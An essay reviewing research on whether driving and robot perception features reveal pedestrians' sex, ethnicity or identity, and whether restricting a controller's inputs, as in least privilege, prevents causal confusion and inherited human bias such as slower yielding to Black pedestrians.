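# Perception modules that reveal more than a controller needs, and whether restricting inputs helps

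## What a perception module passes to a controller

Machines that act on what they sense, such as driverless cars and warehouse robots, usually have two parts. A perception module, or backbone, turns the raw output of cameras and other sensors into a description of the surroundings. A controller, also called a planner or a policy, chooses an action from that description. Engineers used to design the description by hand, typically as a list of objects and their positions. Increasingly, they take it from general-purpose vision models trained on very large collections of images. These descriptions can reveal the age, sex or ethnicity of the people in view, and sometimes their identity.

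A controller that receives information it doesn't need might act on it. One proposed remedy is input restriction, also called feature minimisation, which limits the controller's inputs to what its task requires. Whether this can work depends first on what the perception module passes to the controller.

### A car at a crossing

Take a driverless car approaching a pedestrian crossing that has no traffic lights. Someone is standing near the kerb, and the controller has to choose between yielding and driving on. It needs the person's position and speed. It needs to know about occlusion, that is, whether something such as a parked van hides part of the pavement from the sensors. It also needs some estimate of whether the person intends to cross. It has no need of the person's identity, ethnicity or religion. These are unneeded attributes: the controller can do the task well without them. (Age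 is less clear, since a child may behave differently at a kerb from an adult.)

Intention is a difficult item on the list because no sensor measures it. A human driver guesses it from how people stand and where they look. But the pixels that show which way a head is pointing also show a face and perhaps a headscarf, which the controller doesn't need. Engineers therefore have to choose how much of the image to pass on.

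### Two interfaces

The older choice is a list of objects. *MoST* (Mu, Ji and colleagues, 2024), from the driverless-car company Waymo, worked with a typical one. It represents each road user as a box with seven numbers (three for the position of its centre, one for its heading, and three for its length, width and height), plus a velocity. Engineers can read such a list and edit it, for example by moving a box to create a new test scene. The list has no field for religion, but it does include height, which gives a hint of a person's age and sex.

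The newer choice is a learned embedding. An embedding, or representation, is a list of numbers that a network computes from an input and passes to the next part; the individual numbers are its features. Mu and colleagues ran camera images through a large image model that other researchers had trained. They matched the resulting features to points measured by lidar, a laser scanner that gives distances, then grouped the points by object and pooled the features within each group. In one of the formats that Waymo released to other researchers, each element of the scene gets 256 numbers, and no engineer assigned a meaning to any of them. Waymo withheld the camera images, partly because they could leak faces and number plates. How much this protects people depends on what an outsider can recover from the embeddings.

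One argument for the embedding is that a list discards information. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that planning modules in older pipelines may work from abstractions that omit information in the original sensor stream. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, made a stronger claim in an interview for Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He argued that nobody can write down a set of variables that suffices for good driving, because the task has "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer". For example, a box leaves out a pedestrian's pose and gaze, which Mu and colleagues mention.

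Waymo's own cars use both interfaces, according to its December 2025 company post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and outputs objects, semantic attributes and embeddings. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, runs alongside it and handles rare and complicated scenes. Waymo trained this model using Google's Gemini. Both feed a "world decoder", which acts as the controller by predicting what other road users will do and generating a path for the car. On a slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), the labels on the decoder's inputs include objects, two kinds of embeddings, semantics and text tokens.

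Embeddings are used largely because training can change what they contain. Software compares the decoder's output with what happened on a recorded drive and computes an error. It then works backward through the network, adjusting each internal setting slightly to reduce that error. Because adjustable settings also produce the embeddings, the corrections also reach the perception components, which gradually come to supply whatever helps the decoder. Training can make the entries in a hand-designed list more accurate, but it cannot add an entry for a raised hand or a patch of ice. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) restates this advantage, saying that fewer and larger models let "the data, rather than brittle human priors, determine what is relevant". The same arrangement gives rise to the worry about unneeded attributes, since nobody has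 decided that ethnicity is irrelevant.

The other argument for passing more than a list of boxes is that it can help in rare scenes. Waymo's example is a vehicle on fire with clear lanes beside it. A list of boxes would show a free path, while the vision-language model can add a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Mu and colleagues tested embeddings on a related task, predicting where road users will go over the next eight seconds. Adding embeddings to the object list raised soft mAP, a precision score for predicted paths on which higher is better, by 6.6 per cent overall and by 12.4 per cent on about 4,000 especially hard scenes. When they deleted half of the road users' boxes to imitate detection failures, the predictor with embeddings still scored about as well as the box-only predictor did with no boxes deleted.

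One result in the same paper points the other way, and it bears directly on the crossing. Removing the embeddings of road users, while keeping their boxes, lowered the score only from 0.432 to 0.427. Removing the embeddings of unclassified objects lowered it to 0.411, level with having no embeddings at all. Mu and colleagues suggest that a box is enough to describe most road users' motion, and that a scene contains few of them anyway. If so, much of the benefit of the rich interface comes from things that are not people, and a designer might keep it for debris and road surfaces while passing on only boxes for pedestrians. I would not lean on this too hard

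The score, though, averages over every kind of road user and scene, and pose and gaze ought to matter most when a person is hesitating at a kerb.

A richer encoder also does not always perform better. *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (2026) compares a vision-language encoder with a vision-only one, each feeding the same kind of planner. The two complemented each other, mostly in unusual cases, and neither was consistently better.

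Waymo keeps the object list because engineers can check it. The structured part supports safety validation while the car drives, and a separate onboard layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are instead developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Waymo holds that pure systems of this kind do not meet its safety bar. According to Understanding AI, the real differences are probably smaller than either side admits. They still matter for input restriction, because a network without a boundary between perception and control has no obvious place to limit what information passes from one to the other.

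### Encoded, within reach, in use

Suppose someone suspects that the car yields less readily to pedestrians of one ethnicity, and blames the embedding. This explanation is right only if the embedding encodes ethnicity, the controller can access that information, and the controller uses it. People often treat these conditions as one, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the next.

A representation encodes an attribute if someone can predict the attribute from it. The standard test is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the representation. For the crossing, they would collect embeddings of a few thousand pedestrians of known ethnicity, train the probe on some, and test it on the rest. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the features. Researchers score probes by accuracy or by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative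 one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, the original model *f* maps an input *x* to an output *y*, layer *l* computes *f<sub>l</sub>(x)*, and the probe *g* maps *f<sub>l</sub>(x)* to some property *z*.

What reaches the controller depends on which layer's output it receives. A perception module may encode ethnicity in its early layers but output only a box, so the controller never receives the ethnicity. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) traced information through the layers. They used a driving simulator to make images that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present, and trained linear probes at every stage of six small models. Presence was easy to read from the middle of the vision encoder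 to the final layer. Orientation, meaning whether someone or something faced left or right, was at best implicit in the spatial layout of the encoder's features. Which way a pedestrian faces would be useful to a controller at a crossing, so passing the controller more information does not guarantee that it receives the useful information.

Theodoridis and colleagues also warn that when a linear probe fails to find information, that information may still be encoded nonlinearly. A controller is usually a much larger network than a probe and may be able to extract it. Showing that a controller can't recover ethnicity therefore requires more evidence than a failed linear probe.

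A controller uses an attribute if changing only that attribute, or the model's evidence for it, would change the controller's action. If *r* is the representation and *π* is the controller, this means that *π(r)* differs from *π(r′)* for some *r* and *r′* that differ only in their evidence for the attribute. At the crossing, a tester would change only the pedestrian's apparent ethnicity and see whether the car still yields.

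Experiments on other systems show that a model can encode information it doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent when the training sentences had mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

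A robot policy can encode information about its task without acting on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked four robot policies to pick up a different object from the one that normally went with a scene. Linear probes identified the requested object from the policies' features with high accuracy, but in simulation the robots went for the usual object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials and the requested one in at most 13 per cent. The instruction still affected behaviour, since replacing it with a random sentence cut one policy's success on one group of tasks from 98 per cent to about 12. A controller can rely on an input for one part of its behaviour and disregard it for another, so a test for reliance has to specify which decision is being tested.

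Conversely, a low probe score does not rule out that a model relies on a feature. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested image models that count objects and found that swapping some middle-layer features changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. None of these experiments involved a pedestrian's ethnicity or a moving car, so they show that what a model encodes can differ from what it uses, but not how often this happens at a crossing.

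### Least privilege

In computer security, the principle of least privilege restricts components that might misuse their access. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone suspects misuse.

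Under least privilege, the controller at the crossing would receive position, speed, occlusion and some estimate of intention, and nothing that reveals identity, ethnicity or religion. This would also help auditors, who could start with a short list of fields and what they correlate with before having to analyze a large network.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to base access on permission, with refusal as the default. A mistake in such a scheme tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a scheme of exclusions lets something through and may go unnoticed. The object list works by permission, since it omits any information that has no field, unless the permitted fields imply it. An embedding from which engineers have tried to remove ethnicity works by exclusion, so it protects only the attributes that somebody thought to remove.

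The analogy is imperfect because Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about files and areas of memory, which a computer can grant or refuse access to individually. They set aside the problem of people inferring protected data without direct access to it. That problem is central in an embedding, where ethnicity has no entry of its own to withhold, so learned features needed a formal version of the rule.

Capability creep is unplanned growth in what a system can infer or do, caused by a component that can do more than its task requires. Suppose a car company replaces its pedestrian detector with a general-purpose vision model so that the car can interpret a police officer's hand signals. If the new model's features also reveal pedestrians' religion, the system has gained an ability that appears in no specification. The older, related term "function creep" refers to changes in what people use a system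 for. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that talk of creep makes such changes sound exceptional, when developers build these systems to be repurposed. The objection partly applies to capability creep, since companies choose general-purpose models for their breadth, but a company can choose a broad model without deciding that its car should be able to infer a pedestrian's religion.

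Alignment here means that the controller acts on the considerations its designers intended, in both tested and untested scenes. Advocates of input restriction propose it as an alignment tool because a controller cannot respond to a difference that is absent from its inputs. If two pedestrians of different religions produce identical inputs, the controller has no basis for treating them differently, whatever it learned in training.

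## How attributes outside the task get into the features

Learned features usually distinguish people in more ways than the task calls for. This happens even when a network only learns to sort faces into two groups.

### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, gave the first systematic demonstration of what they call "overlearning", in which a network trained for a simple objective also learns to recognise sensitive attributes that are not part of that objective.

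Suppose a small network labels face photographs as male or female. Its early layers detect simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger ones. The last hidden layer passes 64 numbers to a final step, which weighs them to choose a label. Training corrects the network when the label is wrong, but doesn't penalize it for anything else the 64 numbers reveal. Jaw shape helps to tell men from women, but it also varies from person to person, so a network that measures it picks up some evidence of identity.

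Song and Shmatikov trained such a classifier on each of two public collections. UTKFace has over 23,000 faces with race labels, and their copy of FaceScrub had 74,000 pictures of 500 people. They shrank every picture to 50 by 50 pixels. They then simulated an attacker who sees the last layer's numbers but never the photograph. The attacker runs some pictures of people whose race or identity is known through the classifier, and trains a second small network to predict race or identity from those numbers.

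On UTKFace, the attacker named the right race for 62.18 per cent of faces, compared with 42.52 per cent for always naming the most common race. On FaceScrub, the attacker picked the right person out of 500 for 33.65 per cent of pictures, compared with 1.42 per cent for guessing. Some of the FaceScrub accuracy comes simply from knowing a person's sex, which rules out many of the 500, but an attacker who knew only that and always named the most photographed man or woman would be right less than 3 per cent of the time. The attack needs labelled pictures of the people it identifies, so it could not have identified a stranger.

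The effect also appeared outside face recognition. The attacker used a network trained to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones to identify which of 365 kinds of place a picture showed, and was right 31.03 per cent of the time, compared with 1.37 per cent by guessing. The attacker also used a network that estimated the age of Twitter users to identify which of 151 people had written a tweet, and was right 38.46 per cent of the time, compared with 6.93 per cent by guessing.

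Song and Shmatikov found that race can get into the features even when all the training pictures show faces of a single race. They trained gender classifiers on such pictures and then tested them on faces of four races. The attacker's accuracy on race was between 60.81 and 61.99 per cent, almost the same as before. The features learned for telling men from women still separated the races once the attacker supplied labels.

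Song and Shmatikov compared their gender classifiers with networks they had trained directly on race or identity. The lower layers of both kinds of network computed very similar features, and the similarity appeared early in training. On FaceScrub, even the upper layers were similar. Attributes outside the task seem to get into the features because the lower layers learn features that are useful for analyzing faces in general, whatever the label.

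They also suspect that varied training data makes overlearning worse. A gender classifier trained on pictures of 500 people ended up further from its random starting state than one trained on the same number of pictures of 50 people. This evidence is thin because it comes from a single dataset and distance from a random start is an indirect measure of how general the features are. If they are right, the huge datasets used to train today's vision models should produce a great deal of overlearning.

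### Why a stated purpose does not limit what a model has learned

The same features make it easy to adapt a model to a different use. In a procedure Song and Shmatikov call re-purposing, the attacker keeps a network's trained lower layers, replaces the rest with new upper layers, and trains the result to predict a sensitive attribute. The labelled set used for this training is only 2 to 10 per cent as large as the original training data. For FaceScrub, the low end is on the order of a thousand pictures. To test whether the old layers helped, Song and Shmatikov trained an identical network from scratch on the same small set.

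Re-purposing the FaceScrub gender classifier to recognise individuals beat training from scratch by 7 to 15 percentage points, and re-purposing the Twitter model to recognise authors beat it by 7 to 13 points. The gain for race on UTKFace was smaller, between 0.25 and 4.72 points. For patients' ages in medical records, Song and Shmatikov's figures show the re-purposed model doing slightly worse at three of the five training set sizes, although they write that re-purposed models always did better.

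This comparison also answers an objection to the first experiment. Even an untrained network passes on much of the picture it receives, so an attacker might identify people better than chance even if training on gender taught the network nothing about identity. But if the attacker does better with the trained network's features than with an untrained network's, given the same pictures and labels, then training on gender made the features more useful for identifying people.

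A model's purpose determines which answers count as errors in training, but not which features the network learns in order to produce its answers. Song and Shmatikov conclude that a company cannot list everything its model has learned to recognise. Deleting the training data doesn't remove these features from the model. The researchers therefore want regulators to focus on how organisations use models. Their attempts to train sensitive information out of a network mostly left some of it readable or worsened performance on the main task.

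Overlearning is one way capability creep happens. An engineer who builds a driving planner on someone else's image model follows much the same steps as Song and Shmatikov's attacker. Both keep the trained layers, attach new ones, and train on data from the new task. The engineer isn't trying to predict anyone's race, but features that correlate with race are available to the planner from the start of training, and whether it learns to use them depends on whether they reduce its error.

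### Encoders trained without a task

Most general-purpose encoders, unlike a gender classifier, have no specific task from which their designers can work out what ought to be irrelevant. Meta's DINOv2 learns from unlabeled photographs. Its training gives two copies of the network different crops of the same picture and adjusts one copy to match the other's output. OpenAI's CLIP learned by matching 400 million pictures to the text that accompanied them. Neither objective specifies what information the encoder can discard. A person's apparent age and sex stay the same from one crop to the next, and a caption may well mention them, so both kinds of training can reward an encoder for keeping them.

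Driving systems are starting to inherit such features, as in Waymo's MoST.

In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) measured what 41 of these encoders reveal about ordinary face photographs. They trained simple classifiers on the unchanged encoders' features and tested them on people absent from the classifiers' training data. With CLIP and related encoders, the classifiers were about 99.9 per cent accurate on gender and about 95 per cent on ethnicity, which was divided into four groups. With DINOv2, the best classifiers reached 98 to 99 per cent on gender and 87 to 91 per cent on ethnicity.

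The ethnicity scores are less impressive than they look. On the features of a third encoder, SAM, three kinds of classifier all scored exactly 76.00 per cent on each of three versions of the model. They almost certainly predicted the largest group every time, which would make 76 per cent the score for guessing. DINOv2 and CLIP still score well above that.

SAM is the exception. It was trained to segment images, or trace the outlines of objects, and its features revealed very little about the people in the photographs. Even the best classifier on those features identified gender correctly only 82 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the version. Its training rewarded finding the edges of a face, a task for which the person's identity is of little use. A designer who wants to limit unneeded attributes might therefore choose an encoder partly by the task it was trained on.

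Encoders differ much more in how much their features reveal about identity than in how much they reveal about gender. Sony and colleagues compared pairs of photographs by the similarity of their features, with no extra training, and set the threshold so that 1 per cent of pairs showing different people counted as matches. On one standard collection, the best CLIP-type model matched 96.77 per cent of pairs showing the same person, while DINOv2 matched 25 to 31 per cent and SAM about 5 per cent.

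A 1 per cent error rate is lenient, because a camera that checked each passer-by against a list of 10,000 people would produce about a hundred false matches per person. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) at the identity-verification company Persona aimed for one false match in 10,000 and trained a linear probe to extract identity information from the features. On photographs of celebrities the probe had never seen, it recognised 19.8 per cent of true pairs from CLIP's features and 5.7 per cent from DINOv2's when given the most training data. Features from ArcFace, a model built for face recognition, gave 94.0 per cent. These figures are approximate, because the celebrity test used only about 6,400 pairs of different people, too few to measure such a low error rate precisely. George and colleagues also tried to rebuild recognisable faces from the features,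 but almost never succeeded with the general-purpose encoders. In most tests, they weakened the identity signal further by removing the directions that carried most of it.

So a general-purpose encoder's features can be used to predict a person's sex reliably from a clear face photograph, and their ethnicity well. The features work poorly for picking a stranger out of a crowd, though CLIP's work noticeably better than DINOv2's.

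Such attributes are also spread through the encoder rather than held in one removable part. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for them in a CLIP model used to predict people's occupations from everyday photographs. The model has 384 attention heads, small units that each gather information from across the image. They found four heads in the last layers that carried gender information. Neutralising these heads reduced the association between gender and predicted occupation only from 0.381 to 0.362, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect for age was weaker and less consistent, which they take as a sign that age is spread more widely through the network.

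### Evidence from medical images

Most other measurements use medical scans from hospitals, which are stored with patients' details. The scans are taken at close range in a standard position, so the results don't provide direct evidence about street scenes. They are still useful because they cover several of the same encoders, or closely related ones.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, trained linear probes on the features that three encoders computed from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The AUROCs were:

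| Encoder | Learned from | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Scientific images with captions | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | General photographs | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

DINOv2 learned from ordinary photographs, yet a weighted sum of its features separates chest X-rays of men from those of women almost perfectly. A weighted sum also predicts the patient's self-reported race with fair accuracy, though clinicians cannot read race from an X-ray. A company that listed only the attributes its engineers could see in the images would have missed race. RAD-DINO's figures are probably too high, since its training data included CheXpert.

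How much the features reveal about an attribute depends on the images as much as on the encoder. When Sharma (2026) probed DINOv2 models in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, the AUROC for sex was 0.99 on chest X-rays but only 0.62 and 0.71 on two collections of retinal photographs. RETFound, an encoder trained on retinal images, did no better on the first collection and only slightly better on the second. An audit of an encoder on one kind of image may therefore be a poor guide to what its features reveal on another.

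Re-identification is also much easier with some images than with others. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) used two collections in which the same people had returned for brain scans over months or years. They computed features for every scan with five unmodified encoders, none trained to recognise individuals, then checked whether the most similar other scan belonged to the same person. With AnatCL, an encoder trained on brain scans, the match was correct for 92 per cent of scans in a collection of 150 people and 99 per cent in a collection of 69. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, had been trained only on natural photographs, but its matches were still correct for 82 and 97 per cent of scans. Guessing would be correct about 1 per cent of the time.

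Critics have attributed some earlier results of this kind, on other medical images, to near-identical pictures in the data. Bajar and colleagues reduced that risk by dropping repeat scans from the same session. Their control experiment suggests that anatomy explains the result, because 15 hand-chosen brain measurements matched 75 per cent of scans in the larger collection and nearly all in the smaller. A short, readable list of measurements can therefore also identify people if the measurements are distinctive enough.

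SAM-Med3D, the segmentation encoder in this study, complicates the encouraging result for SAM. It was again the worst at linking scans of the same person, at 14 and 78 per cent. But a classifier could read a patient's sex from its features with 86 to 89 per cent balanced accuracy, compared with 68 to 69 per cent for AnatCL, the best at linking. An encoder that hides identity fairly well may still reveal sex, so a single privacy score would be misleading. The five encoders also differ in design, training data and image preparation, and Bajar and colleagues warn against attributing the differences in results to any one of these.

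### What a probe result does and does not show

A successful probe shows only that the features reveal the attribute. It doesn't show, for instance, that people whose attributes are easy to read are also the most exposed to other attacks on their privacy.

Askari and Golnari tested this idea for membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a person's record was in a model's training data. They trained 200 small diagnostic classifiers on top of each encoder, each on a random half of 10,500 patients, so that each patient's data trained exactly 100 of them. If those 100 scored a patient's X-rays very differently from the other 100, an attacker could tell that the patient had been included. They then compared each patient's exposure to this attack with how confidently a probe placed the patient in the right age, sex or race group.

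The study found practically no relationship between how easily a patient's attributes could be read and how exposed that patient was to the attack. It had set the standard in advance: a correlation counted as zero only if its whole margin of error lay within 0.1 of zero, which is stricter than failing to find an effect. All 72 comparisons on CheXpert met this standard, and the largest correlation was 0.035. On a second dataset, 22 of 28 met it. The six exceptions all concerned age, and patients whose age was easier to read were slightly less exposed. The design of the classifier mattered far more. On RAD-DINO's features, the attack's AUROC was 0.694 against a simple linear classifier and 0.907 against a larger one trained for just as long, although the two were about equally good at diagnosis. Patients with unusual findings were also more exposed.

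The paper's title is broader than this result. Membership inference is the least relevant kind of exposure for a pedestrian at the crossing, whose picture was probably never in the training data. The pedestrian's worry is that someone who obtains the car's features could work out their ethnicity or link today's walk to last week's. Inferring ethnicity depends on the features encoding it.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different probe may still find the attribute. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tried several kinds of probe on six encoders in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. On MedCLIP's features, a linear probe for sex reached an AUROC of 0.59, close to guessing, while a small neural network reached 0.94. For race, a method that looks up the most similar patients scored between 0.53 and 0.62 across the six encoders,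 and the small network scored between 0.67 and 0.80. Two-dimensional plots of the features showed no visible grouping by sex, race or age. An auditor who relied on the plots, or on the weakest probe, would have passed encoders even though a planner could still infer sex or race from their features.

A successful probe also doesn't show that a model's predictions rely on the attribute. On one of the two retinal collections, Sharma found that DINOv2 encoded the least age information of three encoders, yet removing age and sex hurt its glaucoma predictions the most. On the other collection, the encoder with the most age information was also hurt the most, but by a very small margin.

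### No measurements yet from driving or robot encoders

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a probe of a driving or robot encoder for age, sex, race or identity. The nearest evidence concerns cars that share bird's-eye-view features, which are map-like summaries of their surroundings. In *Privacy-Concealing Cooperative Perception for BEV Scene Segmentation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to rebuild the original camera image from the features one car would send to another. The rebuilt images were rough, scoring 0.35 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, but they could show the type and colour of nearby vehicles, which would be enough to follow a particular car. The data came from a simulator, and Wang and colleagues did not test for anything about people.

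Research on bias in driving has so far not addressed whether a car's camera features carry attributes such as a pedestrian's ethnicity or religion. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026), for instance, puts these attributes into a written description of the scene, so it tests only how a language model responds once it has the information.

The face results probably overstate what a car's features reveal about a distant pedestrian, whose face may cover only a few pixels. But a car's cameras capture the whole body and often the clothing, over many frames. Further training on driving data could also make these attributes harder to recover from the features, or preserve them if they help predict how people move. The missing experiment is to probe driving models for a pedestrian's age or sex, which would not be hard. Theodoridis and colleagues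 have already probed driving models for whether a pedestrian is present and which way things face, and the same method would work here, given street images labelled with age or sex. Repeating it at different distances would show how close a pedestrian has to be before the features reveal these attributes.

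## How a controller comes to act on attributes it did not need

Many driving and robot controllers learn by imitation. Engineers record an expert, usually a person, doing the task and train a network to predict the expert's action from the sensor data at that moment. A controller trained this way can treat pedestrians differently by ethnicity even though no engineer intended it. The expert may have ignored ethnicity but reacted to something that correlated with it in the recordings, so the network learned to use ethnicity instead. Or the expert may have treated people differently by ethnicity, and the network copied that accurately.

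### Causal confusion

A controller can accidentally learn to act on an input that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. This is called causal confusion, a term from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), which uses a car's dashboard to illustrate the problem.

Suppose two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. This is useless on the road, because the light comes on only once the car is already braking. The second network has only the view of the street, so it learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

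Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal the fault, because the expert made those recordings too and the light still coincides with braking. This correlation fails only when the network drives, because the preceding actions are then its own rather than the expert's.

The controller learns a function *π* from the sensor readings *X<sub>t</sub>* at time *t* to the expert's action *A<sub>t</sub>*. Some components of *X<sub>t</sub>* cause the action, and the rest are nuisance variables like the light. The previous readings and action, *Z<sub>t</sub>* = [*X<sub>t−1</sub>*, *A<sub>t−1</sub>*], influence every component of *X<sub>t</sub>*, so a nuisance variable can come to correlate with the action. The correlation can be strong. In MountainCar, a toy problem in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, de Haan and colleagues added a nuisance variable, the expert's previous action,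 to the two readings that determine the next action. The real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654. Ranking the inputs by shared information would therefore put the nuisance variable ahead of one of the real causes.

In five tasks, researchers trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the previous move as an extra input. In the video games, they added this input by printing a number for the move in a corner of the screen. The networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the number predicted the expert's held-out moves better than the one that did not, but played worse.

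They also reprint figures from an earlier experiment, in which other researchers trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Some networks received a record of the car's own recent positions and others did not:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
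| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

A car's recent path is useful to a driver, but it also gives away what the expert was just doing. The network that had it predicted the recordings better, drove about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. (The collision counts varied so widely that I would put little weight on them.)

De Haan and colleagues propose a form of input restriction as a remedy, using experiments to decide what to leave out. They train one network to work with any subset of the inputs, run it with different subsets, and keep the subset that scores best. On MountainCar and a simulated hopping robot, tens of trial runs recovered most of the lost performance, and the inputs they kept were the real causes. But the method relies on each input representing one thing. When they blended MountainCar's inputs with a fixed rotation, so that every number mixed causes with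 nuisance variables, the score fell from −137 to −145. The numbers in an embedding are mixed in much the same way. Trial runs with the wrong inputs can also do much more harm in a real car than in a toy problem.

These experiments did not involve attributes of people, but the same thing could happen with them. Suppose a company records drives in two districts. In one of them, many women wear headscarves, and drivers yield more often because traffic is slow. A network trained on both districts could learn to associate headscarves with yielding, and it might then yield less readily to women without headscarves in a third district.

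### The problem since 2019

The problem persists in later work. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, observe that driving networks score well against recordings but much worse when they drive in a simulator, and they name causal confusion as the most important reason. Their own baseline, trained by pure imitation, succeeded in only 14.89 per cent of merging and overtaking scenarios. This is some evidence against input restriction, because the baseline's planner already received compact features of individual lanes and road users instead of a full image.

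They attribute the fault partly to the actions being copied. Human drivers drift from the centre of the lane out of habit or inattention, and a network trained to reproduce the drift will learn to associate it with something in the scene. They therefore trained the planner on targets taken from the perception module. It had to choose a lane, follow the middle of it, and keep clear of the predicted positions of other road users. Success rose to 54.17 per cent. It is hard to say how much of this came from less causal confusion, since training on the new targets also directly teaches the car to keep its lane and avoid collisions.

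A cleaner case comes from robotics. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026), Guo, Dong and colleagues leave a trained robot policy unchanged and add a small module that corrects its movements. A human operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the module learns the correction *a<sub>h</sub>* − *a<sub>b</sub>*, where *a<sub>h</sub>* is the operator's action and *a<sub>b</sub>* is the action the policy would have taken. Giving the module *a<sub>b</sub>* as an input, though seemingly natural, lets it produce the −*a<sub>b</sub>* term by copying that input with the sign flipped. It must then learn *a<sub>h</sub>*, the operator's entire action, from a few examples. Guo and colleagues prove that, for any amount of data, learning the correction with this input is the same problem as learning the operator's entire action.

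In a simulated task of sticking a pad onto a target, the unaided policy succeeded in 57.5 per cent of attempts. The correction module raised this to 95 per cent. When the module also received *a<sub>b</sub>*, success fell to 40 per cent, worse than with no module. Each figure averages only ten trials, but the gap is large and the proof predicts it. The fix was to withhold that input and pass on only the size of the intended movement.

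Guo and colleagues call causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning". They also mention a rival diagnosis, that the classic failures come from covariate shift. On this view, small errors carry the controller into situations that the expert never recorded, where it hasn't learned how to act. If covariate shift is the main problem, recording experts as they recover from the controller's mistakes should help more than taking inputs away.

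Designers can withhold a harmful input only if they know which one it is, and in a camera image someone first has to find it. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) describe a robot arm that learns to fetch a coffee cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands next to the cup. The robot may learn to reach for a spot beside the bowl, and then fail when someone removes the bowl. In their system, a human teacher attaches markers to the objects that matter and describes them in words, and the robot learns features that keep information about those objects and drop the rest. The markers are needed only during training. This approach suits tasks where a person can say what is relevant. *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes the robustness of large pretrained policies to irrelevant visual content as unresolved.

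### When the expert is biased

All of this work assumes that the expert behaves well and that the network misidentifies the causes of the expert's behavior. That assumption may be false at a pedestrian crossing.

In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) tested drivers at a marked crossing without traffic lights in downtown Portland, Oregon. Black pedestrians waited about 32 per cent longer than White pedestrians for a driver to yield, and twice as many cars passed them.

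According to an earlier report by Goddard and colleagues (2014), the pedestrians were six men in their twenties, three Black and three White, matched for height and build and dressed in the same grey shirt and khaki trousers. Each man made 15 crossings. He stepped up to the kerb as a group of cars approached, turned towards them, tried to make eye contact, and waited until someone stopped. In the 88 crossings that the researchers analysed, the Black men waited an average of 9.79 seconds and the White men 7.40 seconds. An average of 2.02 cars passed a Black man before one stopped, compared with 0.98 for a White man.

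Oregon law requires drivers to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the crossing, so the experiment measured courtesy rather than obedience to the law. Goddard and colleagues suggest signals that make stopping compulsory as one remedy, reasoning that bias has the most influence when drivers can choose whether to stop. A driverless car at an unsignalled crossing has the same discretion unless its designers remove it with a rule.

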